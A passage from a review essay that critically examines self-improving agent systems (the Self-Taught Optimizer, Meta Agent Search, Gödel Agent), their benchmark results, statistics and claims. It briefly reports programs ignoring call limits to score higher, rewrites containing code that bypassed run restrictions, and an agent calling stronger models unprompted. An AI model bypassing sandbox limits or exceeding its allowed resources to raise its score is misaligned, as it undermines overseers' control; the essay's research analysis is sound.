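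Another useful comparison would be a single larger round. STOP used about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round in each run, or about 9,000 over three rounds. The seed improver could have used the same number of calls in one round with three times as many candidates. If that had produced an equally good improver, running the rounds in sequence would not have mattered.

### Weaker models

The average score fell over successive rounds with both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open-weight model. Only three of the 25 runs that Zelikman and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 (12%) gained at least 3%. Mixtral's score fell more gradually, partly because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as rewording the prompt or improving the documentation.

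STOP has little protection against such declines. It keeps a single improver rather than an archive, and the seed always returns one of its new candidates, even when the current version is better. After a bad round, the next round therefore uses a worse improver. Comparing new candidates with the current version would have prevented some of these declines, but chance differences in the scores would still have let some bad changes through.

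Some GPT-3.5 runs failed in a different way. When most proposals made solutions worse, the highest-scoring program could be one that returned the solution it was given. Once such a program became the improver, it returned its own code unchanged in every later round, so the run could make no further progress.

### The gap between task skill and self-improvement

The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves parity programs, but in the next round the improver has to improve an improver. Zelikman and colleagues chose this measure on the intuition that a program that is good at one task will tend to be good at the other, and they list its indirectness as a limitation. In late 2025, researchers began to test directly whether the two abilities are linked.

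GPT-3.5 produced an example of how self-improvement can fail. Some of the improvers it wrote altered each line of a program with a small probability, replacing strings at random. This did little harm to the short parity solution but damaged the improver's own longer code. If each line had, for illustration, a 2% chance of being ruined, a 10-line program would survive intact 82% of the time and a 50-line program only 36% of the time. Such an improver could score acceptably on the task and still ruin its own code in the next round.

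Scoring self-improvement directly is difficult because the definition threatens to be circular: a good improver is one that produces good improvers. An appendix to the paper offers a way out, using programs M that need no starting solution. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, score M on the downstream tasks, which gives ũ(M). On tails, have M produce a successor, and toss again for the successor:

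- u_λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ;
- u_λ(M) = u_λ(M(u_λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

The process ends after 1/λ tosses on average, so the score is well defined. The result after k generations has a weight of λ(1 − λ)ᵏ. With λ = 1/2, the program's own task performance counts for a half, its successor's for a quarter, and so on. With λ = 1, only task performance counts, as in the meta-utility that STOP uses in its experiments. A smaller λ would reward improvers for the quality of their descendants, but Zelikman and colleagues note that this score takes more computation to evaluate.

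Chen and colleagues count the comparison between the seed and its successors as a same-start test, the only one among the eight established works in their comparison set that claim a better improver. But the code to be improved was a parity program, so the test can show that I₃ is better than I₀ at improving parity programs, but not which is better at improving improvers. Chen and colleagues also record the result as "mixed", presumably because scores rose with GPT-4 and fell with the other models. The proposed method came out ahead in all 22 other improver comparisons that they found in studies claiming a better improver.

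### Transfer to other tasks

When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, its prompts contained only the improver's code and a general description of the meta-utility. They did not include the parity task, so GPT-4 could not deliberately tailor the improver to it. Selection could still have favoured improvers that happened to work well on parity.

To test for this, Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that four rounds of the parity experiment had produced and applied it unchanged to five other tasks. They picked one of the better performers, so the results show what a good run, rather than an average one, can produce.

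| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the chosen improver | Difference between the improvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a programming contest puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 points |
| Quadratic assignment, placing facilities at locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 points |
| 3-SAT, finding values that make a logical formula true | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 points |
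| Maxcut, splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 points |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 points |

The chosen improver did better on all five tasks, though its advantage on quadratic assignment was very small. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures. The tasks are also similar. In each, a short program solves a small, well-defined problem under a time limit, and a function scores the result immediately.

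The printed code of the chosen improver suggests a simple reason for much of the gain. It sends the seed's request at three different temperatures, while the seed sends it at one, so it has three batches of candidates to choose from. Suppose that a candidate program either solves all the 3-SAT formulas or none, and that the seed's single batch contains a working program 21.2% of the time. Three such batches would contain one

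1 − (1 − 0.212)³ ≈ 51%

of the time. The same reasoning for noiseless parity, starting from the 50% that guessing gives, predicts a rise from 59.3% to about 73%. Under this rough assumption, extra sampling would account for more than half of the gain on both tasks. The varied temperatures may explain some of the rest. The greedy baseline would have helped to separate these effects, but the paper reports it only for the parity task with noise.

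Using more of the available budget does benefit the program's users, but the gains soon run out. Once an improver makes every call it is allowed, it has to find better candidates with the same number of calls to improve further.

An appendix gives a mathematical reason to expect transfer. If D contains n tasks drawn at random from some distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the meta-utility of every improver up to l characters long is within

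ε = √((l · ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ))/n)

of its expected score on new tasks from that distribution. Here |Σ| is the number of different characters. For programs of up to 2,000 characters, an alphabet of 100 and δ = 5%, reducing ε to 10 points would take more than 900,000 tasks. In the experiment, D consisted of five copies of one task. The theorem therefore offers no practical assurance about these improvers, and the case for transfer depends on the table.

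### False gains

At one point the parity score exceeded 1000% because a program returned its predictions in an array whose shape didn't match that of the correct labels. Zelikman and colleagues had calculated accuracy by counting the predictions that matched the labels and dividing by the number of labels, and they had not allowed for a difference in shape.

A score above 100% can arise if the predictions form a column and the labels a row, because the numerical library then compares every prediction with every label. With 20 test strings, that makes 400 comparisons instead of 20. A program that guesses at random matches about 200 of them, and 200 divided by 20 is 10, or 1000%. That would have beaten a perfect solver's 100%, so any improver that picks the highest score would have chosen the random program.

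An accuracy of 1000% is obviously wrong, but an error that turned 60% into 70% would have looked like progress. The printed score function for noisy parity now flattens the predictions before comparing them. The one for noiseless parity still doesn't, although an average of 81.7% makes an error as large as the 1000% one unlikely there. The printed function for quadratic assignment also looks wrong, because the task is to keep costs low but the function adds them up and treats a higher total as better. The paper says that the printed descriptions can differ from the code the researchers ran, so this may not have affected the results.

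When the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits on calls, most programs kept to them at first, but those that ignored them scored higher and so were more likely to be selected. In a separate test, fewer than 1% of the rewrites contained code that bypassed a restriction on how programs could run.

### STOP on the five conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Met | GPT-4 could rewrite the improver's entire code, and each new version ran the next round |
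| Persistence | Met | Every round started from the previous round's improver |
| Generality | Partly met | One improver did better on five unused tasks, all of them small algorithmic problems |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The system chose the changes, while people set the tasks, meta-utility, budgets and number of rounds |
| Sustained returns | Partly met | With GPT-4, later improvers beat the seed from the same start, but no control isolates the recursion |

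Li and colleagues are stricter on persistence because STOP's rounds can improve only the scaffold, but this restriction affects what the system can change rather than whether the changes last.

The paper does not report an important test of generality, which is running an improver written by GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The experiments with those two models started again from the seed, so it is unclear whether the improved programs depend on the model that wrote them.

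STOP's autonomy extended beyond changing its search strategy. The improver includes the line that picks the best candidate, so GPT-4 could rewrite the selection rule, and did so when it proposed simulated annealing. But it could not change the meta-utility. The researchers also tried several versions of the seed's prompt before the experiments and kept the one that led to the most novel proposals.

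Sustained returns is the hardest condition to judge, because the evidence falls between "met" and "not tested". The average score rose over three rounds, and later improvers beat the seed when they started from the same solution. That comparison is stronger evidence than a rising score alone because it held the starting point fixed. However, the improvers had equal allowances but used different amounts, and the test measured their effect on parity programs, not on an agent that would go on to improve itself.

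### The title and the abstract

In the paper's title, "recursively self-improving" refers to a program improving the scaffold that calls a model. Zelikman and colleagues say in the abstract that this is not full recursive self-improvement, and they acknowledge that it falls short of what Good and Schmidhuber had in mind. They also did not believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts write by hand.

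Zelikman and colleagues became more cautious in describing their work. The October 2023 version of their paper lists among its contributions a demonstration that the system "can successfully recursively improve itself". The 2024 version keeps that phrase but presents the work as a case study and adds that the self-improvement takes place within a defined scope.

"Recursively" fairly describes the procedure, since each improver rewrote itself and the result ran the next round. "Self-improving" is fair if it means that the final program was better than the seed at improving task code, at least with GPT-4. The paper's evidence does not support the stronger meaning, that the program became better at improving itself, and the abstract's caveat about the unchanged model does not cover this limitation. A test would need to check whether I₃ was better than I₀ at writing I₄.

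## August 2024: Meta Agent Search

Unlike the Self-Taught Optimizer, which changed its improver from round to round and kept no lasting task agent, Meta Agent Search builds up a collection of task agents using an improver that stays the same. Its results therefore give an idea of how far a search can get without recursion.

Hu and colleagues present the algorithm as an example of a research area they call automated design of agentic systems, or ADAS. A method in this area needs a search space (the agents it could produce), a search algorithm and an evaluation function. Most earlier methods searched only for better prompts and left the rest of the scaffold as people had written it. Hu and colleagues chose Python code as the search space, so candidates can differ in their prompts, tools and order of steps. Later papers often use "ADAS" as the algorithm's name.

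### The loop

The improver is a language model with a fixed set of instructions, called the meta agent. Hu and colleagues gave it a framework of fewer than 100 lines of code for routine work, such as sending a request to a model and reading the reply. The meta agent defines a new agent by writing a single function, named "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer. The function can call a model any number of times. A simple version might request five answers and return the most common one.

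Each round has five steps:

1. The meta agent receives the archive, which holds the code and score of every agent so far. At the start it contains designs from the research literature, such as chain-of-thought prompting (the model reasons step by step) and Self-Refine (the model criticizes and revises its own answer).
2. The meta agent describes an idea for an "interestingly new" agent, names it and writes its forward function.
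3. Two further prompts make the meta agent check its work. The paper's main text describes both as checks for novelty, but in the printed prompts only the first raises that question. The second is a request to revise the code with the help of a list of common mistakes.
4. The program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
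5. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, even if the score is low.

With M for the meta agent, A for the archive, f for a new agent and s for its score, this is

fₜ₊₁ = M(Aₜ), and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ ∪ {(fₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)}.

M has no time index because its code, instructions and model stay the same from the first round to the last. Only the archive in its prompt grows. The new agents answer test questions and never take over the design work.

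### The ARC experiment

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Hu and colleagues used only grids of up to 5 × 5 cells, with 20 puzzles for validation and 60 for testing. The agents had to write a program that applied the rule and could test it on the example pairs first. GPT-4 designed new agents for 25 rounds, and the agents themselves ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5.

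The best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the 60 test puzzles, averaged over five attempts at each, compared with 8.0% for the best known design. That is about eight puzzles instead of five. With margins of error of 3.9 and 3.2 points, the two ranges overlap.

Selection probably accounts for some of the difference, because Hu and colleagues ran every discovered agent on the test puzzles and picked the top ones by test score. If all 25 agents had a true accuracy of 10% and each gave 300 independent answers, the highest score would still average about 13.4%. This estimate is somewhat too high because all the agents faced the same puzzles, but it is close to the reported figure. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) confirmed the procedure with the original team and suggest that it may explain why the published ARC results appear to improve steadily.

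The ARC run also provides the paper's main evidence that later designs build on earlier ones. In round 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best, and many later designs reused this pattern. Later rounds introduced varied feedback (round 5), expert reviewers for qualities such as efficiency and simplicity (round 11), and simulated human feedback (round 12). None of these three ideas scored highly at first, but the best agent combines them all. It drafts five programs and keeps those that solve at least one example pair. A simulated human and three simulated experts then comment on each program, the agent revises it three times, and a final step writes an answer based on the three best programs.

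The meta agent did reuse ideas from the archive, but it is less clear that these ideas improved the agent it designed, because Hu and colleagues did not test versions without them. The printed code also appears to contain a mistake. A line meant to remove repetition splits all the feedback into single words, discards the duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order. The model that revises the program therefore receives jumbled words instead of the reviewers' sentences.

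The agent writes up to 20 programs per puzzle and tries each one on the examples, which is a simpler part of the design and the part that clearly works. It can call the model 41 times for one puzzle, whereas the best known design samples five answers and combines them. Some of the gain may come from making more calls, as with the Self-Taught Optimizer.

### Reading, mathematics and transfer

Hu and colleagues also ran a 30-round search on each of four question-answering benchmarks. They tested the resulting agents on 166 questions for the science benchmark and 800 for each of the others. The reading score is an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

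| Benchmark | Best known design | Prompt optimization | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, starting with an empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

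The gains over the best known design are 13.6 points in reading and 14.4 in mathematics. On the other two benchmarks they are 3.7 and 3.0 points, less than the margin of error of about 4.5 points for such a difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many of these questions, in which case a better scaffold could help little. This fits the argument that a fixed model limits what rewriting can achieve.

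In mathematics, the search did 14 points better when its archive started without any known designs. Hu and colleagues think starting without them may have encouraged broader exploration. The difference could also be chance variation between searches.

To test transfer, Hu and colleagues ran the three best agents from the mathematics search on other benchmarks. The best of them beat the known designs by 25.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 13.2 points on GSM-Hard. In reading, the best of the three scored 71.9, which is 6.1 points above the known designs but well below the 79.4 of the agent designed for reading. The agents showed no clear gain on MMLU, and all three scored slightly below the best known design in science.

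The three best ARC agents were also tested with other models. These results are better evidence than the original ARC scores, since a lucky run with GPT-3.5 would not carry over to another model. With GPT-4, the three agents solved 30.0%, 32.3% and 37.0% of the puzzles, compared with 23.0% for the best known design. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one agent solved 48.3%, compared with 39.3% for the best known design, but the other two only matched it. The abstract's statement that discovered agents "maintain superior performance" across domains and models is therefore too strong. The method can also fail on a new kind of task if its framework lacks the necessary tools, as *AgenticRed* (2026) reports for automated attacks on a model's safeguards.

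### Does a growing archive make a better designer?

Although the meta agent never changes, its proposals could improve as it sees more examples, just as an engineer with records of 30 past projects may design better than one with records of seven. Hu and colleagues make a version of this argument when they say their method uses the model's ability to learn from its prompt to "learn to learn". This counts as meta-level change on the looser reading, which treats the archive as part of the improver.

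If the argument is right, the same meta agent should do worse when it cannot see its earlier designs. Hu and colleagues report no such comparison, but El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran one. They used the same four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents, and ran 30-round searches in which the meta agent could read one of three things:

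- the whole archive, as in Meta Agent Search;
- only the seven starting designs, so that each round ignored the work of earlier rounds;
- the seven best-scoring agents so far.

The table gives the test scores of the agents that did best on the search questions, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best starting design | Whole archive | Starting designs only | Seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
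| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

El and colleagues conclude that the meta agent does worse when it reads the whole archive than when it ignores earlier designs. The average scores support this, but nearly three quarters of the gap comes from the mathematics benchmark. The gap on the other three benchmarks averages 1.3 points, too small to mean much with three runs and at most 200 test questions. The safer conclusion is that the archive brought no measurable benefit. El and colleagues also say that showing the meta agent the seven best agents improves results further. The average score was 0.3 points higher on the questions that guided the search, but lower on the test questions.

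The whole-archive column also shows the results of a near-repeat of the original experiment, with much smaller gains. Reading improved by 7.1 points instead of 13.6, and mathematics by 2.8 instead of 14.4. The starting designs and test questions were not identical, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a rival method, argues that information gets lost as past designs accumulate in the prompt, so the model has trouble working out what raises the score. This may explain why the archive didn't help. The scores may also be too noisy to learn from. In the ARC experiment, each agent's validation score came from 20 puzzles, each attempted five times. An agent with a true accuracy of 10% could easily score from 4% to 16%, a range wider than the gap between the best discovered agent and the best known design.

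Jwalapuram and colleagues reran the search on GPQA with GPT-5, a newer model that might make better use of a long archive, and found that scores often peaked early and then fell or levelled off. They did not run the search without the archive, so the comparison by El and colleagues remains the more direct test of the archive's effect.

### Variety and cost

If the agents produced by a search solved different questions, a system could send each question to the agent best suited to it. El and colleagues compared which questions the agents got right and found a lot of overlap. Agents from the whole-archive searches were the least alike, but this is partly because the similarity measure makes failing agents look different.

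For 95.9% of the questions, at least one of the 90 agents designed without the archive had the right answer. The figure was 94.2% for agents designed with the whole archive. These figures exaggerate what a system combining the agents could do, because 90 agents guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with four options would almost certainly include one that was right.

The searches by Hu and colleagues cost about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other benchmarks, mostly to test the new agents. Whether such a sum is worth paying depends on how often people use the result. Suppose an agent costs C₀ to design and c per question to run, and answers a fraction a of the questions correctly. Over n questions, the cost per correct answer is

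(C₀ + nc)/(na),

which falls towards c/a as n grows. If c/a is higher than for a known design, the new agent never repays its design cost, however often it runs. An agent that raises accuracy from 40% to 50% but doubles the cost per question is an example.

El and colleagues found that the cost of designing agents paid off after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, and only when the meta agent ignored its earlier designs. When the meta agent used the whole archive, the cost never paid off on any of the four benchmarks, and each new agent cost steadily more to write as the archive grew. Their measure assumes that a wrong answer costs no more than the calls that produced it, so a user for whom mistakes are expensive could reasonably pay more for higher accuracy.

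The comparison looks no better with newer models. Jwalapuram and colleagues compared Meta Agent Search with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over five answers. With GPT-5 on GPQA, the discovered agents scored 85.2%, compared with 87.4% for the vote. The search and its agents cost $832 in total, while the vote cost $46. Among the discovered designs, those with some form of voting did slightly better than average, while more specialized forms of coordination added almost nothing.

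*HierFlow* (2026), which presents another competing method, also reports poor results for Meta Agent Search. The search averaged 69.7 over five benchmarks, below the 71.1 of Self-Refine, a hand-written design from 2023.

### What the paper claims

Hu and colleagues claim that Meta Agent Search can "progressively invent" agents that do much better than known designs, but they don't claim that it improves itself. They discuss self-reference only as an idea for future work, under the name "higher-order ADAS". They write that the method could also be applied to the meta agent, since it is itself an agent, and then perhaps to the agent that improves the meta agent.

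Later writers generally acknowledge this limit. Zhang and colleagues, whose team included all three of the 2024 paper's authors, describe its meta agent as fixed and used a similar set-up as a control for the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hyperagents* (2026) has the same kind of control, and Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search as an example of a method whose improver does not change. El and colleagues leave Meta Agent Search out of their list of recursive self-improvement systems. Li and colleagues treat it as a forerunner of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which also requires new agents to be able to make further changes themselves.

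The word "progressively" is the more doubtful part of the 2024 paper's claim. It suggests that later designs are better because they draw on earlier ones, but the comparison by El and colleagues shows no sign of this.

### Meta Agent Search on the five conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Not met | The meta agent's code, instructions and model stayed the same |
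| Persistence | Met | The archive kept every new design, and later designs reused earlier ideas |
| Generality | Partly met | Gains carried over to other mathematics problems, to reading and to GPT-4, but not to science |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The meta agent chose the designs, while people fixed its instructions, the tests and the number of rounds |
| Sustained returns | Not met | The last improver was identical to the first, so it could not be better |

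Persistence here applies only to task agents. The verdict depends only on whether later rounds built on the stored designs, not on whether those designs were useful.

The verdict on sustained returns follows from the system's design alone. If the archive were counted as part of the improver, the verdict would depend on the results of El and colleagues. Those results show no benefit from the archive but are too noisy to rule one out, so the verdict would change to "not tested".

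## October 2024: Gödel Agent

Meta Agent Search rewrote task agents but not its own improver. Two months later, Yin and colleagues used the same four question-answering benchmarks to test Gödel Agent, which can rewrite almost all of itself, including its task policy and the code that decides what to rewrite. It is named after the Gödel machine but, like the other systems, judges its changes by test scores rather than by proof.

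### How a running program replaces its own parts

A Python function's name is a label that points to code in memory, and Python looks up the label each time the program calls the function. If the program points the label at different code, the next call runs that code without a restart. Programmers call this monkey patching. A Python program can also read the source text of its own functions and turn new text into a working function during the run. An agent can therefore send its code to a language model, get back a rewritten version and install it while still running.

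A function that has already started keeps running its old code until it finishes. If the main function ran 30 rounds in a loop and the agent replaced it in round 3, rounds 4 to 30 would still follow the old instructions. Yin and colleagues avoided this by making the main function recursive, which means that it calls itself. Each round starts with a new call by name, so round 4 runs the version installed in round 3.

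The starting improver has two parts, I₀ = (f₀, o₀). The decision function f₀ gives GPT-4o the agent's code, its latest score and a goal, and GPT-4o replies with a list of actions. The action function o₀ carries them out. Four actions are essential:

- Inspect itself: the agent reads its current code, both the task policy and the improver.
- Interact with the task: the agent runs the policy on validation questions and receives a score.
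- Update itself: the agent replaces part of the policy or the improver with code that GPT-4o has written.
- Continue: the agent calls the main function again, which starts the next round.

In the published algorithm, an update takes effect whether or not it raises the score. The algorithm has no archive and no rule for rejecting a bad version. Yin and colleagues write on their project page that "regressions are rolled back", but this happens only if GPT-4o initiates the rollback. In the goal prompt, they only advise it to return to an earlier state if an error persists.

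In one round logged in the paper, the policy for mathematics questions was scoring 45% on the validation set. GPT-4o noted that the questions came in several languages, that the policy forced every answer into a whole number, and that it sometimes skipped steps. It proposed translating the questions first and adding a second request to check the reasoning, but the best mathematics policy in the paper does neither.

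### What people supplied

The agent could change its task policy and its whole improver, and could add new actions, but it could not change the weights of the language models. People chose the benchmarks, the starting policy (chain-of-thought prompting) and the limit of 30 iterations. Yin and colleagues adapted the scoring scripts in their released code from those for Meta Agent Search.

The improver started with four optional aids: a step for thinking before acting, an error handler, a tool for running code and a tool for calling language models. If an action fails, the error handler stops the current list of actions and passes the error message to the next round. Yin and colleagues removed the aids one at a time and measured the effect on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, where the full system scored 64.2%.

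| Aid removed | MGSM score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 49.4% | −14.8 points |
| Thinking before acting | 50.8% | −13.4 points |
| Running code | 57.1% | −7.1 points |
| Calling language models | 60.4% | −3.8 points |

Yin and colleagues say that removing the last two tools lowered the score less because the agent could write replacements itself. It did not make up for the loss of the other two within its 30 iterations, and removing either one left its score below Meta Agent Search's 53.4%. The agent's success therefore depended a good deal on an improver that people had designed well.

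The goal prompt also helped the agent by recommending techniques to explore, including debate between models, stepping back to general principles, and assigning roles. Yin and colleagues write that the prompt has nothing to do with the particular tasks, and it doesn't mention any of them, but all three techniques are among the hand-designed methods in the paper's comparison. The agent's best policy for reading comprehension uses roles. It asks a "reasoning expert", a "mathematical reasoning expert" and a "historical context analyst" for five answers each and takes a vote.

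### Results on the four benchmarks

Yin and colleagues ran the agent six times on each benchmark, with up to 30 iterations per run. GPT-4o wrote the changes, and the policies had to use GPT-3.5 to answer questions. Each run used 128 validation questions (32 for the science benchmark, GPQA), and the final policies then answered separate test questions.

The table compares the results with the published scores of Meta Agent Search. If the 95% intervals of two scores have margins a and b, the margin of their difference is √(a² + b²).

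| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought prompting | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent | Gain over Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 1.5 ± 1.1 |
| Multilingual mathematics (MGSM) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 10.8 ± 4.9 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 1.3 ± 4.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 0.3 ± 4.6 |

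The two systems are indistinguishable on MMLU and GPQA. The advantage in reading is barely larger than the margin of error, and only mathematics shows a clear difference. The paper fairly describes these as "optimal or comparable results".

Even the mathematics result is less certain than its margin makes it look. Yin and colleagues took all the baseline figures from Hu and colleagues instead of rerunning the earlier methods. The margins also don't account for variation between searches. Meta Agent Search's mathematics score has ranged from 41.2% in the near-repeat by El and colleagues to 67.5% with an empty starting archive. With that empty archive, Meta Agent Search did at least as well in mathematics as Gödel Agent, even though its improver was fixed and Gödel Agent could rewrite its own.

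It is also unclear how six runs were reduced to one score per task. An appendix describes the printed policies as the best ones found. If the table reports the best of six, its scores are what a user could get from six runs, and a typical run would do worse.

Yin and colleagues put the cost of a complete 30-iteration run of Gödel Agent at about $15, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search. Most of Gödel Agent's cost came from resending the history of earlier iterations, which grew longer each time.

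### What the agent wrote

The best mathematics policy prompts GPT-3.5 for five step-by-step answers, with instructions to verify each step and give a whole number, and returns the most common answer. The design is almost the same as self-consistency, which scored 28.2% in Hu and colleagues' figures.

Two such similar designs should not score 36 points apart. Small differences in the prompt, especially in instructions about the form of the answer, may matter a great deal on this benchmark. The two papers' set-ups may also differ in some other way that affects the scores. The version in the log quoted above made only one request per question and already scored 45%, which also suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the prompt or set-up. Rerunning the self-consistency baseline in Gödel Agent's own set-up would have shown how much the search contributed.

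The other printed policies show that flawed code can still score well. The science policy requests five answers from a single role, a "science professor", with the temperature at zero, and takes a vote among them. Yin and colleagues describe the answers as highly diverse, but they will be nearly identical with these settings, so the vote adds little. The MMLU policy shows the model worked examples before each question, and one of them is filler, with the question "Lorem Ipsum?" and the answer A.

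### The version without constraints

Yin and colleagues also ran the agent without restricting it to GPT-3.5. It scored 90.5 on DROP, 90.6% on MGSM, 87.9% on MMLU and 55.7% on GPQA. These scores were between 9 and 26 points higher than the restricted version's.

The paper attributes this gain mainly to the agent's requests for help from stronger models such as GPT-4o, which nobody had told it to make on these tasks. Calling a better model is a sensible way to answer more questions if one is willing to pay for it, but it is weak evidence that the agent can improve a program. In the notation (θ, Σ), the rewriting changed which θ the policy called, and most of the gain came from a model that OpenAI had already trained. Measuring the scaffold's share would require comparing these scores with GPT-4o's under the original chain-of-thought prompt, but the paper doesn't report that baseline.

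This kind of gain is also hard to repeat, because once the policy uses the strongest model available, the next round cannot switch to a stronger one.

### A hundred trials

Few of the papers on self-rewriting agents report how often a run fails. Yin and colleagues ran 100 optimization trials on MGSM and counted three kinds of trouble:

- In 4% of the trials, the program ended unexpectedly.
- In 92%, performance dropped temporarily at some point.
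- In 14%, the final policy was worse than the one the agent had started with.

With 100 trials, the true rate of failed optimization plausibly lies between about 7% and 21%. At a rate of 14%, a user who ran the agent six times would have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.86⁶) of at least one run that made things worse. The user can manage this by testing the final policies and discarding the bad ones, but failures would matter more for an agent that worked unsupervised on a single copy of its code.

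Yin and colleagues present two policies from one mathematics run as examples of novel policies, but they also show that the agent could rewrite itself badly. The policy from the sixth iteration no longer calls a language model. It collects the numbers in the question, adds them if the text contains "sum" or "total", subtracts or multiplies them for a few other English words, and otherwise answers 0. The benchmark consists of word problems in several languages, so this policy must fail on almost all of them. By the twentieth iteration the policy was calling GPT-3.5 again, but it prompted the model for "authentic semantic directive flows", and a comment in its code referred to a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

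The agent did usually recover, as *Gödel Agent* reports, and this is a strength of a system that reads its own results. However, the starting policy was only around 30% accurate, so finishing above it was not a demanding standard. *POLARIS* (Kakade, Srivastava and Karande, 2026), a later system for small models, changes its policy more cautiously, by turning failures into small patches and applying conservative checks to them.

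The 4% of trials that ended unexpectedly typically did so when the agent edited its own improvement code and broke it, which made further rounds impossible. A bad edit to the policy lowers the score, but the agent can repair it in the next round if the improver still works.

### The Game of 24

Yin and colleagues looked more closely at individual runs on the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

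In one run, the policy began by asking a language model for the solution. After six failed attempts to improve this, the agent threw the approach out and wrote an ordinary search program, which tries every combination. There are few enough to try. The first step has 12 ordered pairs of numbers and 4 operations, the second has 6 pairs and the third has 2, which makes 48 × 24 × 8 = 9,216 sequences. The new policy reached 100% accuracy without using a language model at all. (The printed program returns a list of steps followed by "24" and not a single expression, so the perfect score depends on a scorer that accepts this form.)

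A system that could edit only prompts would not have found this solution, but Meta Agent Search could have, since its agents are also Python code. The change was to the task policy and is a standard programming exercise, so Gödel Agent could have made it without first getting better at improving itself.

In other runs the agent kept the language model. Checking answers with code raised accuracy by more than 10%, and retrying with additional data raised it by more than 15%. The agent also edited its improver, collecting more detailed error traces, adding a way to run optimizations in parallel, improving its logs and removing redundant code. This is the paper's most specific account of changes to the improver, but the paper reports no measurement of them.

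Yin and colleagues then varied the starting policy. Stronger policies improved faster but gained less. They designed one weak policy to answer in the wrong format. The gain from 4% to 78% at the top of their project page comes from these runs. Every run began with the same improver, so the size of the gain depended heavily on how much was wrong at the start. None of the runs with weaker starting policies overtook tree of thoughts, a hand-designed method in which the model explores several partial solutions. Yin and colleagues conclude that current models make it hard for the agent to go beyond the best known algorithms.

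### Did the changes to the improver help?

These gains can count as recursive only if some of them come from edits to I, not just edits to π. The paper's comparisons cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of edit.

Unlike Gödel Agent, Meta Agent Search has a fixed improver, but the two also differ in their prompts, archive, feedback and cost, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of letting the improver change. The designing model may differ too, since Hu and colleagues identify theirs only as GPT-4. Chen and colleagues list this as the Gödel Agent paper's only comparison between improvers and classify its budget as partly matched.

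In an appendix, Yin and colleagues compare Gödel Agent with random sampling. They took 30 samples from GPT-4o using the starting policy's prompts, and accuracy on MGSM stayed around 30% while Gödel Agent's climbed. The samples received no feedback and didn't build on one another. The result shows that feedback and accumulated changes help, but a system with a fixed improver also has both.

Removing the four aids comes closer, because it changes only the improver. It shows that a better improver produces better policies, with differences of up to 15 points. But people made those changes, so it is unknown whether the agent's own edits to its improver helped as much, had no effect, or made the policies worse.

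A fixed-improver control would have been easy to run. The researchers would accept updates to the function that answers the questions and reject updates to everything else:

πₜ₊₁ = I₀(πₜ, rₜ, g; θ).

The control should keep the growing history in the prompt, because that could help a fixed improver too.

Reusing an improved improver on a new task would be another test. After a run on mathematics, the researchers could keep the final improver I₃₀, give it the original chain-of-thought policy for reading comprehension, and compare its gain with that of I₀:

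G(π₀, I₃₀) > G(π₀, I₀)?

Yin and colleagues stress that the same implementation adapts to different tasks, but they restarted the agent from its initial version, I₀, on each benchmark. Nothing it had learned about improving programs in one domain carried over to the next.

### Gödel Agent on the five conditions

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Partly met | The whole improver was open to change, but the reported edits affected only error traces, logs, redundant code and parallel runs |
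| Persistence | Met | Each round started with the code that earlier rounds had left in memory |
| Generality | Partly met | Gains held on new questions from the same benchmark, with no test of a finished policy in another domain or with another model |
| Autonomy | Partly met | The agent chose its changes and whether to undo them, while people set the tasks, scoring, goal prompt and starting tools |
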